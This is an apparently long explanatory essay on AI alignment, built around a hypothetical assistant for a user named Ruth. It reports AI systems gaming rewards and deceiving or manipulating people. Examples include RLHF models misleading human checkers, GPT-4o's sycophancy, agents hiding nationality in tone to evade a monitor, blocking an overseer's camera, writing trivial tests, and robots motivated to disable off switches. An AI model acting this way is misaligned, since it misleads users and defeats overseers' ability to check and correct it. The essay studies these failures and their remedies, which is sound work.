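*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a simple prediction task, due to Kääriäinen, in which this kind of growth actually occurs. Each answer builds on the previous one, so a slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. A predictor that errs 1 percent of the time when given the correct previous answer gets about 29 answers wrong in a sequence of 100 when it has to rely on its own previous answers.

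Their remedy, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), brings the person back during training:

1. Record the person and train a copy on the recordings.
2. Let the copy act, and note the situations it gets into.
3. Have the person say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new copy, and repeat.

The copy now learns how to behave after its own mistakes. Using it instead of the person adds roughly *uT*ε at most to the total cost, where ε is now the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If the person can always recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the added cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If some mistakes spoil the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

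This *u* is small for a staff lunch on the wrong day and very large for the sale of Ruth's house. Christiano's crater argument works best if *u* stays small for every mistake the AI is at all likely to make.

DAgger also suggests that the pseudo-genie's questions are better used to collect training data. A 5 percent query rate is poor for catching a rare remark, but the answers make quite good training data because the questions arise in situations that the machine reached by itself. Forty such answers a year could teach Ruth's assistant more than a much larger set of old emails, provided that someone tells Ruth how the calendar got into that state.

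### Does the square go away?

These results seemed to show that copying a person passively, without corrections from them, is much worse than copying with corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the gap is smaller than it looked. They studied copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to train language models to predict text. If the copy assigned probability *p* to what the person did, the loss is log(1/*p*). The loss is about 0.1 when that probability was 90 percent and 4.6 when it was 1 percent.

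Instead of adding up errors step by step, they looked at the chance that the copy departs from the person at any point in a run. Until the first departure, both are on the same path. It therefore doesn't matter whether one measures this chance along the person's path or the copy's, and no compounding enters the calculation. (Christiano's weak claim about the pseudo-genie rests on the same observation.) For a person who always does the same thing in the same situation, the copy's shortfall in total reward after *n* recorded runs is, with high probability, at most

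8*R* · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

*R* is the largest total reward that a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate copies considered in training, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee has no separate term for the length of the task. If each step can earn up to one point, *R* equals the length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse on longer runs once the rewards were put on a common scale.

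The result requires the copy to apply one rule throughout the task rather than learn a separate rule for each step. Modern neural networks already do this. A more serious problem is that people sometimes answer differently in the same situation. Foster and colleagues proved that, for such a person, the number of recorded runs needed can still grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the person during training. This worst case does not arise under a condition much like a small *u*.

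The candidates must also include an exact model of the person, and nobody has an exact model of Ruth. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no candidate is exact. They measured the distance between the copy's runs and the person's, taking each run as a whole. Even when the best candidate is only a small distance from the person, the usual training method, which uses the logarithmic loss, can pick one whose distance is larger by a factor that grows with the number of steps.

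Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no training rule that adds up a penalty for each step can avoid this, even when the learner may question the person. A method that compares whole runs avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. For one simple family of models, they showed that no efficient algorithm can do very much better if a standard assumption from cryptography holds.

In theory, compounding is therefore avoidable when the predictor can represent the person perfectly, but not otherwise. How much it matters for a pseudo-genie depends on how badly real models mispredict people and whether the errors tend to cancel out.

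### How well language models predict a particular person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report one of the more encouraging results in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used each person's transcript to answer surveys as that person would. People don't always give the same answers when they retake a survey, so the researchers repeated it two weeks later and used each person's consistency as the standard. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as they matched their own.

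Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less favorable result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. A digital twin here is a language model given one person's answers to a long series of earlier questions. Across 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2 on average. The detailed personal data made the twins better at capturing differences between people, but hardly better at predicting a particular person's exact answer.

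These findings can be reconciled, because a model can score well on accuracy by giving the popular answer while capturing little of what makes Ruth different from her neighbors. Correlation mostly measures how well the model captures those differences, and a pseudo-genie must do well on both measures.

The twins' mistakes were partly systematic. They predicted educated, well-off and politically moderate people better than others, and their answers varied less than people's did. Like the machine that always predicts silence, they favored typical answers and missed unusual ones. An assistant with this fault would serve some users worse than others, and asking it again wouldn't help, because its errors would be in the same direction each time.

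Survey answers are only a rough substitute for orders. Ruth's assistant would have her calendar and years of correspondence, and "move the lunch" is easier to predict than an opinion about foreign aid. Both studies also used models well behind today's best. I would not read their percentages as forecasts for a 2026 assistant, but the missing variation is a reason to test predictors on people's rare answers as well as their average ones.

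### A copy that asks when its models disagree

The pseudo-genie asks at random times. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks when it is unsure, and proved a result about its behavior over its whole lifetime. Most earlier theory assumed that the learner could start afresh after each attempt, which their imitator cannot do.

It keeps a list of possible models of the person, each with a weight, and updates the weights whenever the real person answers. It takes seriously every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and the ones ranked above it. For each possible action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these serious models gives:

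chance of taking action *a* unaided = the smallest probability of *a* among the serious models

chance of asking = 1 − the sum of these chances over all actions

Suppose Ruth's assistant has two plausible models of her. In one, there is a 90 percent chance she would move the lunch and a 10 percent chance she would offer the contractor seven in the morning. In the other, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. The assistant takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it moves the lunch 60 percent of the time, offers seven o'clock 10 percent of the time, and asks Ruth the remaining 30 percent. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

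This does better with Yudkowsky's barrels. "She always says red" and "she says red nine times and then white" fit the first nine answers equally well. If both models are on the serious list, the lowest probability for each answer at the tenth barrel is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask. It also asks at the eleventh if a model on the list puts the change there. The imitator can still be surprised by a change predicted only by models with too little weight to make the list.

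Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions dwindle. If one cubes the chance of asking at each step and adds up the results forever, the expected total is finite. The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but it asks less and less often. They also proved that an event which would have been very unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. For an event of very small probability *p* under the person, the bound after *t* steps behaves roughly like

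*t*²*s* / (log(1/*p*))³

where *s* depends on the number of actions, on α and on the true model's starting weight. It applies to runs in which the true model never drops off the serious list, and the chance of its dropping off is at most α divided by that starting weight. Cohen's post on the theorem, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, points out that the limit concerns less and less likely events, and is not a limit over time. In fact the bound gets weaker as *t* grows.

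They tested the imitator on a made-up travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves after seeing strong evidence that somebody has misjudged their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator consulted the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients needed a recommendation on only some of the steps, and the imitator consulted the agent on about 4 percent of those.

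The proven bound is far weaker than this performance. With the example's settings and equal starting weights for the roughly half a million models, *s* is about 2 × 10^50. The bound is then informative only for events whose probability under the agent is below roughly e^(−6 × 10^19), and no event that could happen in the example is anywhere near that unlikely. The theorem shows that this kind of caution works in principle, but Ruth can't use it to work out how safe her house is.

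It also rests on three assumptions. The list must contain the true model of the person, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. The programmers must set α well below the starting weight of that model without knowing which one it is. The bound on unlikely events holds only if the world and the person react to an earlier action in the same way whether the imitator or the person took it. Yudkowsky had set much the same condition for the pseudo-genie.

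A plain prediction doesn't give the same protection. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied agents that pursue a reward while staying close to a Bayesian prediction of what someone trustworthy would do, and found that this restraint isn't reliable. The cautious imitator is safer because it won't take an action if even one of the models it considers plausible assigns that action zero probability. But it has to run many models at every step, which would take a lot of computation with models as large as today's.

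### A predictor that suspects a simulation

Christiano's strong claim excludes a machine that believes it is in a simulation and therefore expects an adversary to replace the person at any moment. This idea follows from a standard way of describing an ideal predictor, although it sounds far-fetched.

Such a predictor considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Theorists call this weighting the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents have both a motive and the means to interfere. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. Those beings might work out that people elsewhere use such a predictor to make important decisions, and might want to influence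 those decisions. They could make their universe output exactly the data in Ruth's inbox for years, and then something different at a moment they choose.

A predictor that believed such a program would predict Ruth perfectly until a decision where accuracy mattered. Its errors would be extremely rare but as harmful as their designers could make them, so a good record would not show that the predictor was safe.

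In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply that a simpler explanation of the data is always available. If the beings choose what to broadcast by picking at random from all the important worlds they could exploit, the predictor could instead assume that its data came directly from one of those worlds, without the beings. Both explanations have to specify which world and where in that world the data come from, so adding the beings doesn't simplify that part. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

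Christiano had defended the idea earlier, in the comments under Cohen's post *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He imagined a civilization that discovers its physics is a tiny computer program and uses a small fraction of its resources to send messages out. If the chance that it decides to do this is only 1 percent, the explanation loses just 7 bits, or a factor of about 100. Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't find out which part of their world anyone reads. He counted 3^80 equally likely possibilities even for a very small machine, and argued that intelligence doesn't help in guessing among them. Christiano answered that they could write in many places at once instead of guessing, and that an ordinary camera on Earth is also a very obscure place to read from.

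That answer addresses the guessing but not the later argument about simplicity, which depends on whether it takes more information to define "important and exploitable world" directly than to describe simple physics and let the inhabitants work out the definition. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former skeptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's position, but it also lists many obstacles. The other universe must be simple, life must evolve there fairly early, and the beings must care a great deal about influencing worlds they can never visit.

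The cautious imitator offers some protection even if the worry is sound. If the beings' program predicts a strange order and the true model of Ruth doesn't, the imitator will probably ask because the two disagree. But this protection requires the true model to be on the serious list. In a discussion of methods like this one, Christiano gave a significant probability to the treacherous explanations outweighing the true one by a factor of 2^100 or more. Programmers would then have to set α below 2^−100. The bound on questions grows with about the fourth power of such a factor, so the bound would be useless. He also doubted that efficient systems would run many explanations side by side, because running one takes much less computation.

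No working AI uses the universal prior, which nobody can compute. Real predictors are trained networks, and it is an open question whether the argument applies to them. The former skeptic guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers his argument possibly rather than probably correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

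## What happens when an AI searches for what a person would approve

The prediction errors described so far come from missing data, drift over many steps, or an adversary. An AI can also run into errors through its own search for high-scoring plans. Ruth's assistant could use its model of her to predict what she would do about the contractor, and do that. Or it could generate thousands of plans, use the model to rate each one, and carry out the plan with the highest rating. The second approach requires the model to be much more accurate.

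Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment under Christiano's crater argument on Arbital. The argument seemed right to him for the sort of actions people actually take, since an action close to a good one might well be good too. But he expected an AI that optimizes to run into extreme cases that nobody foresaw, some of them catastrophic. He made an exception for an AI that samples from a known distribution of human actions.

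A simple calculation supports Carey. Suppose the model overrates one plan in 1,000 so badly that it scores higher than any good plan. If the assistant picks one plan at random from those Ruth might think of, the chance that the model has overrated it is 0.1 percent. If the assistant rates 100 plans and takes the best, the chance is about 10 percent, because it will choose an overrated plan if there is even one in the batch. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99 percent, even though the model's error rate stays the same.

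### Why the winning plan tends to be strange

Edge instantiation is the tendency of a strong optimizer to pick an extreme case that satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. LessWrong's *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article that Yudkowsky edited, illustrates it with an early proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to train an AI to recognize smiling people and give it the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with that goal would fill the universe with molecule-sized smiley faces, because making each face as small as possible produces the most faces.

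The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point more generally, arguing that an optimizer that maximizes some features of a situation tends to push the features nobody mentioned to extreme values. If Ruth asks for as much free time as possible this week and doesn't mention her clients' goodwill, the highest-scoring plan uses up all of that goodwill.

The obvious repairs don't work very well. The article illustrates this with its earlier example of the cauldron that floods the workshop. If the AI may move no more than 50 kilograms, it can build helpers that move the rest. If four buckets of water earn full marks and extra water earns nothing, the AI can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron. If it accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 percent chance, it may still flood the room because some part of its search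 happens to favor that plan for another reason, such as using less disk space. Yudkowsky hypothesizes that most simple repairs will fail this way in very capable systems. A weaker AI might never find the extreme plans, so testing one wouldn't show whether he is right.

All of this applies whether Ruth typed the goal or the assistant predicted it. An order in her own words can also have an extreme solution. In that case, her protection comes from reviewing the plan before the assistant carries it out, so it matters how reliably she would reject a bad one.

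### A correct prediction of a fatal yes

In his exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky described a case in which a person's approval provides no check. An approval-directed agent's search may turn up a fatal proposal that the person would approve by mistake. The agent correctly predicts this approval and carries out the proposal. Better prediction would, if anything, make the problem worse, because the agent would be better at finding such proposals.

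Asking the real Ruth wouldn't help either, since by assumption she would say yes. So this danger comes from searching for approval, and a task AI that searches for plans its user will accept faces it too. Arbital's list of open problems for task AIs includes how an AI can explain a plan to its programmers without choosing whichever explanation is most likely to persuade them.

Christiano had already ruled out using a model of the user this way. He wrote that optimizing plans to get past his objection classifier "seems like it should never ever happen". A pseudo-genie built on imitation follows this rule fairly naturally, because it predicts one order and carries it out. An approval-directed agent is harder to reconcile with the rule, because it already searches against a model of the user when it picks the action with the highest expected rating.

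It is also easy to break the rule by accident. Suppose a classifier misses one objectionable plan in 200, and the assistant responds to each rejection by trying a different plan. After 500 objectionable plans, the chance that at least one has been approved is about 92 percent, even though nobody set out to fool the classifier. The real Ruth would stop reading long before the 500th plan, and she would probably ask why her assistant kept proposing them. A learned stand-in for her would keep judging plans unless someone programmed it to stop or to flag repeated objectionable proposals. In this respect, replacing the person does add a danger, because it removes a natural limit on the number of attempts.

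*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* applies the same worry to whole futures. A search through every possible future would eventually find "siren worlds", which are terrible but look wonderful to anyone who inspects them. Genuinely good futures may be more common, since a siren world has to contain both the horrors and the machinery for hiding them. This would help if the AI chose at random among the futures that pass inspection, but it helps less if the AI picks the one that looks best, because a siren world can devote all its resources to looking good.

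### The block that only looked inserted

The comments under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describe a small real case. The roboticist Chelsea Finn and her colleagues wanted a robot to put a block into a slot. They demonstrated the task, trained the robot to recognize success, and then trained it to achieve what it would recognize as success. The robot held the block some distance from the slot, where it appeared from the camera's position to be in the slot.

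The recognizer could have been good at judging the demonstrations. Every block that looked inserted in them was inserted, so the recognizer had no examples from which to learn the difference between looking inserted and being inserted. The search for a high score led the robot toward the one position where that difference mattered, while a robot that copied the demonstrators' movements would have reached it only by chance.

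The team apparently solved the problem by also giving the recognizer the positions of the robot's joints. They could do this because they saw what had gone wrong and had a second measurement that the trick didn't affect. It is less clear what second measurement could be used alongside Ruth's approval. If a slanted summary persuades her that a contractor is reliable, her opinion won't reveal the slant.

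Christiano's answer was to make the judge stronger than the AI it judges. He pointed out that if the judge evaluates only 1 percent of cases, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the AI does and still increase total computation by only half. He would also have it evaluate the steps of a plan before anyone takes them, and let it examine the computation that produced the plan. He conceded that a weaker AI might still think of a deception that the judge had never considered, and he called this probably the biggest open problem for his approach. Yudkowsky worried that if people are the judges, an AI that maximizes their certainty that something is a burrito might produce a weird object whose appearance somehow makes them completely certain.

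### Taking a random plan from the top 1 percent

Another response is to limit the search. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, the exception Carey had in mind, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes how it works. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected score and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1, it imitates the person. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it approaches a full optimizer, but one limited to actions the person might have taken.

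The guarantee follows from a simple fact. Cutting the list down to the top fraction *q* makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. So for any kind of harm that an action might do,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans Ruth might come up with would lose her a client worth $20,000. A plan drawn from her usual habits then has an expected harm of $2. With *q* = 0.01, her assistant could draw 1,000 such plans, rate them all and choose at random among the ten best. In the worst case, the scoring rule puts every client-losing plan in the top 1 percent. The chance of choosing one is then at most about 1 in 100, and the expected harm is at most about $200. A full optimizer with the same scoring rule could lose the client every time.

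The guarantee is appealing mainly because it requires no knowledge of what is wrong with the scoring rule, but it does require a safe baseline. If one in 50 of Ruth's own plans would lose the client, multiplying that risk by 100 gives a limit of two, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed one. The assistant also can't do much better than Ruth on her best day in a hundred.

The limit weakens quickly if the assistant quantilizes repeatedly. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps, and Ruth would take each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so she would take both about once in a million times. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could take each step with a probability of 1 in 10 and both with a probability of 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as Ruth. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very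 low expected scores. Quantilizing a whole week's plan at once would avoid the multiplication, but would require a trusted distribution over whole weeks.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the idea. He divided the true value of an action into the part the designer wrote down and the part they left out. If the omitted part can do unlimited harm but only limited good, and the demonstrations are decent, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it can do unlimited good but only limited harm, either pure imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it can do unlimited good and unlimited harm, only imitation gives any guarantee.

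He then trained systems on three games with flawed scores. In a driving game, a car earned points for being far to the right, so the optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A simulated one-legged hopper earned points for leaning forward, so the optimizer made it fall over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. Quantilizers beat the full optimizers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopper, and only at *q* = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the experiment is better evidence for limiting optimization than for the theory of how to limit it.

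### Staying close to a learned imitator

A quantilizer needs a distribution that somebody trusts. Nobody can write down the distribution of Ruth's actions, so in practice the assistant would learn it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues examined how much safety survives that substitution. They studied a related restraint that is common in training language models. The model earns reward for good answers and pays a penalty for straying from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

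KL = the average, over what the agent does, of log(agent's probability / base model's probability)

If the base model would do something once in 22,000 tries, doing it every time carries a penalty of about 10 units. The penalty is infinite for anything the base model would never do. A limit on this penalty would therefore be very strong protection if the base model were an exact copy of someone trustworthy.

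A learned copy of Ruth can't rule out an action so completely. Suppose Ruth would never forge a signature. She never forges one in the copy's training data, but the data doesn't cover every new situation, so the copy might give forgery a probability of 1 in 1,000 in one of them. An agent can then forge signatures all day with a total penalty of less than 7 units, if the forgeries all follow from one decision to start. The penalty measures only the agent's distance from the copy, even though its distance from Ruth herself is infinite. A quantilizer built on the same copy has the same problem. With *q* = 0.01, it could commit the first forgery up to 10 percent of the time.

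The main theorem makes this precise for a predictor that uses the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts Ruth well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, perhaps her first day in hospital, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the data equally well until the event, so the longer one keeps its share of the weight. After the event, an agent can follow the reward-seeking program, and its only penalty comes from the program's extra length. This penalty has an upper limit that depends on how simple the reward function and the event are, and on one further number that the program needs. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent continues or how well Ruth has always behaved.

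Collecting more data barely helps. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive a separate program rated the student's replies. Its total divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 units per conversation. The agents learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from establishing the silence, and continuing it added almost none. With 20 units,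 the agent also switched to single spacing, so that more silent turns would fit.

Probably fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly answering a student with silence, so the agent had likely moved much further from human behavior than from the base model. Another language model rated the base model a better teacher than the 20-unit agent 89 percent of the time. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget didn't make the silence less frequent.

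The experiment had only a handful of training runs and used an old, fairly weak model. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the theorem relies on reward-seeking itself being simple, while silence is a simple behavior that happened to earn a high reward. The experiment still shows an agent using a modest allowance once and then behaving as no teacher would. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the base model with their cautious imitator. As long as the true model of Ruth stays on the imitator's list, staying close to the imitator restrains the agent at least as much as staying close to Ruth would. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

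### What happened when developers trained on approval

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had measured the general pattern in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model to play the part of the human and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimized answers against the small models and checked what the large one thought. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose for a while and then fell. When they drew many answers and kept the one that the small model liked best, the true score roughly followed

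true score gained = α*d* − β*d*²

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has vanished by *d* = α/β. Up to the peak, optimizing for predicted approval works, which is why developers do it. Larger reward models with more training data held up better.

No people took part in those measurements, so they can't show what happens when the judge is a human who makes mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested that in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After a model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people with a few minutes to check each answer were more likely to accept its answers, but the answers were no more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and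 18 on programming problems. This is a mild version of Yudkowsky's mistaken yes, produced by ordinary training.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is the most familiar result. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so readily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version had done well in standard evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

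A thumbs-up records what a user likes at that moment, as when Ruth agrees to four o'clock before she remembers the recital. Training on thumbs-ups makes a model more likely to suggest four o'clock, and it may also make the model more likely to do whatever stops her from thinking for another minute. The episode supports both Christiano and his critics. People noticed the failure within days and OpenAI reversed it, as he expected would happen with errors that aren't malignant. That was possible because the flattery was obvious and the company could still replace the model.

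Training on user feedback can also produce less obvious failures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to these tactics. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. Using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

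The users were programs whose responses the researchers had decided, so the 2 percent is not an estimate for real people. But the result does weaken one natural safeguard, which is judging an assistant by how it has treated others. Ruth might recommend her assistant to a lonely neighbor because it has always been sensible with her, but her experience would be poor evidence of how it will treat the neighbor, and so would average approval ratings.

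### Rewarding each step by foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, restrict how far ahead training can search. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for everything that follows from it, so a system can learn to set up a payoff several steps later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It gives credit only for the current step, and an overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful that step looks for the future:

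ordinary training maximizes: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximizes: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

Suppose Ruth's assistant summarizes three contractors' quotes today and earns a reward next week if she picks one quickly. Ordinary training would strengthen any slant in the summary that makes her decide faster. Under MONA, the reward for the summary depends on how an overseer rates it today, and next week's reward doesn't count. The assistant can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues trace this aim to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

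The researchers tested MONA in three environments, each designed to reward a particular trick. In one, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for writing tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on the measured reward but higher on a separate set of good tests. The environment was rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer at the outset so that training had something to improve.

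In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training avoided the penalty by hiding nationality in the tone of the text. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, although their income and expenses were identical. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model's score hardly changed, and it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

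In the remaining environment, a small grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would see the box and end the game. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for pushing in both. With MONA the agent pushed in a single box, but it blocked the camera again when allowed to plan further ahead. With less accurate foresight from the overseer, the agent needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the job at all, but the researchers could still find one at which it didn't block the camera.

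The overseer must not base approval on what happened after the AI acted. In the loan environment, the researchers tried scoring each rewritten application by the outcome of the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The hidden signals came back, because the copy responded to them. Even a prediction market could bring them back, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The safest overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the job itself, but this also restricts the AI the most.

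MONA doesn't remove tricks that take only one step, because the AI still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that looked up the expected test results. A flattering reply is also a single step, so MONA wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o episode. Nor would it stop a single proposal that would be fatal if a person approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable damage.

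Almost by definition, MONA also earns less measured reward than ordinary training. That can help when the measure is wrong, as it was with the programming tests, but it is a loss when the measure is right. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would have been very unlikely to approve it beforehand, so MONA would probably not have learned it. MONA can still improve on imitation. If the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

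A practical version would need a learned overseer, and there is very little evidence on how well one works. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested one in the same grid with the boxes. In the published data from the original experiments, a neural network with ordinary training used the camera trick 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never used the trick and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two trained classifiers, one estimating the chance that a step was part of the intended behavior and the other the chance that it was part of the trick. The best version never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. An agent that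 seldom manages to push a box into the hole has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence about how a fully trained agent would behave.

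## What a learner of short-term preferences does when it is unsure or the world changes

MONA and the quantilizer limit how hard an AI can push for a high score. Another line of research tries to give the AI a reason to be cautious. Suppose an assistant's only aim is to get Ruth what she wants. If it is unsure what that is and expects her to know, letting her decide serves that aim, so nobody has to force it to wait.

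### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce what it would like to do and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The action is worth some amount *U* to the human, who knows what *U* is, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Switching off is worth zero. On average, then, the options are worth:

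acting at once = E[*U*]

switching off = 0

waiting for a rational person = E[max(*U*, 0)]

The last line holds because a rational person allows the action if *U* is above zero and stops it if *U* is below zero. The robot therefore gets whichever of *U* and 0 is larger, which on average can't be worse than choosing one of them in advance. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

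Say the contractor can start on Thursday if someone confirms within the hour. The assistant estimates a 60 percent chance that Ruth would be glad, which is worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the noise would ruin a client's visit, which is worth −20.

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting also beats switching off, which is worth 0. Ruth's answer gives the assistant useful information only because it depends on *U*. If lightning were as likely to cut the power in the good case as in the bad one, waiting for it would never beat the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that takes its goal as given treats a press of the switch in much the same way, as an interruption that gives it no information about the goal. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch unless the person using it is perfectly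 rational.

People sometimes press the wrong button. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so waiting for the toddler's decision would make things worse. The more unsure an AI is, the more human error it should tolerate. The table uses the payoffs from Ruth's case, on the assumption that she gives the wrong answer equally often in good cases and bad ones.

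| Chance that Ruth wants the job | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Gain over the best alternative | Error rate at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

At 60 percent, the assistant should wait for Ruth even if she gets four answers in ten wrong. At 99 percent, it should overrule her if she errs more than about one time in fifty. An assistant that learns about her every day moves down the table, so it has less reason to defer as it gets better at its job.

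A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less sure of people's preferences than its evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty made it defer more but help less. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, since a robot that knows too little about what people want also makes poor proposals.

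### When the right answer is missing from the list

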